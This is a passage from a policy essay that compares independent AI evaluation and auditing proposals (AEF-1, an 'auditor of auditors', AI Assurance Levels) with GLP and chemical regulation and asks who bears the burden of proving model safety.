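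Outside evaluators have begun to write their own standards. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch of a network of independent evaluation organizations, Transluce promised a new standard for their work. Charnock and colleagues describe the forum's standard, AEF-1, as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, and recommends that they also receive relevant information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities.

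An evaluator can refuse bad terms by pointing to AEF-1, a standard that its competitors share. SecureBio included a review against AEF-1 in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra. This review resembles the compliance statement in a GLP report, except that a government inspector may later check whether a GLP statement was true.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a GLP monitoring authority, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Like a GLP authority, it would supervise the organizations that do the work rather than repeat each audit.

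Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and set standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between the industry and auditing would have to wait before starting the new job. GLP has no such waiting period, though one might have slowed Paul Wright's moves between Monsanto and IBT.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe only what the developer provides. At Assurance Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues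 recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

GLP does not grade confidence this way, so readers must judge the quality of the science themselves. An assurance level would have been useful in the GPT-5.5 system card, which includes a two-paragraph summary of CAISI's work alongside evaluations that have published reports. But a grade's reliability depends on the auditor who awards it. If auditors could choose their own level, those who wanted more business would have a reason to set it too high, so the levels also need the accreditation body.

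Inspecting AI evaluators would be difficult because an inspector would need to read confidential transcripts to check the scoring. OpenAI's contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, so a law could give inspectors the kind of access that GLP monitoring authorities have.

### Who has to prove what

European food law makes a company show that its product is safe. Critics can object that AI evaluation instead leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous. Outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, and if they find none in the time they have, the developer releases the model. Every false negative works in the developer's favor. OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 without AISI's confirmation that the final safeguards worked, but a pesticide company missing an equally important study would have to wait.

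This objection applies especially to Anthropic's draft, because the government would have to identify an imminent risk before it could act. More than a dozen advocacy groups addressed part of the problem in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026) in September, that asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. They argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

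The contrast with chemicals is greatest for drugs and pesticides. It is smaller for industrial chemicals. For decades, American companies could start selling a new one unless the EPA found grounds to stop them, and the law did not require the EPA to reach a finding on each one until 2016.

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce writing in a personal capacity, want auditors to start from what the company claims about its safety and check whether the evidence supports it. The company then has to make the case for its safety, and the auditor can reject that case without having found any danger. METR took this approach in its review of Anthropic's risk report. The EU Code similarly requires a developer to justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and the developer may not release the model if they aren't.

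This answers the objection only in part, because under the Code the developer also defines what "acceptable" means. A pesticide company has to show that people's exposure stays below a regulator's limit. If the company could choose the limit, proving safety would be much easier. To address this, the SAFE AI Act would have the government set the standards, and MONITOR would require official approval before release.

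Requiring developers to show that their models are safe would not improve the tests. It would give developers even more reason to favor tests that find nothing, like tests on the rat that barely responds to estrogen. Evaluators would still need enough access and time to find any dangerous ability a model had.
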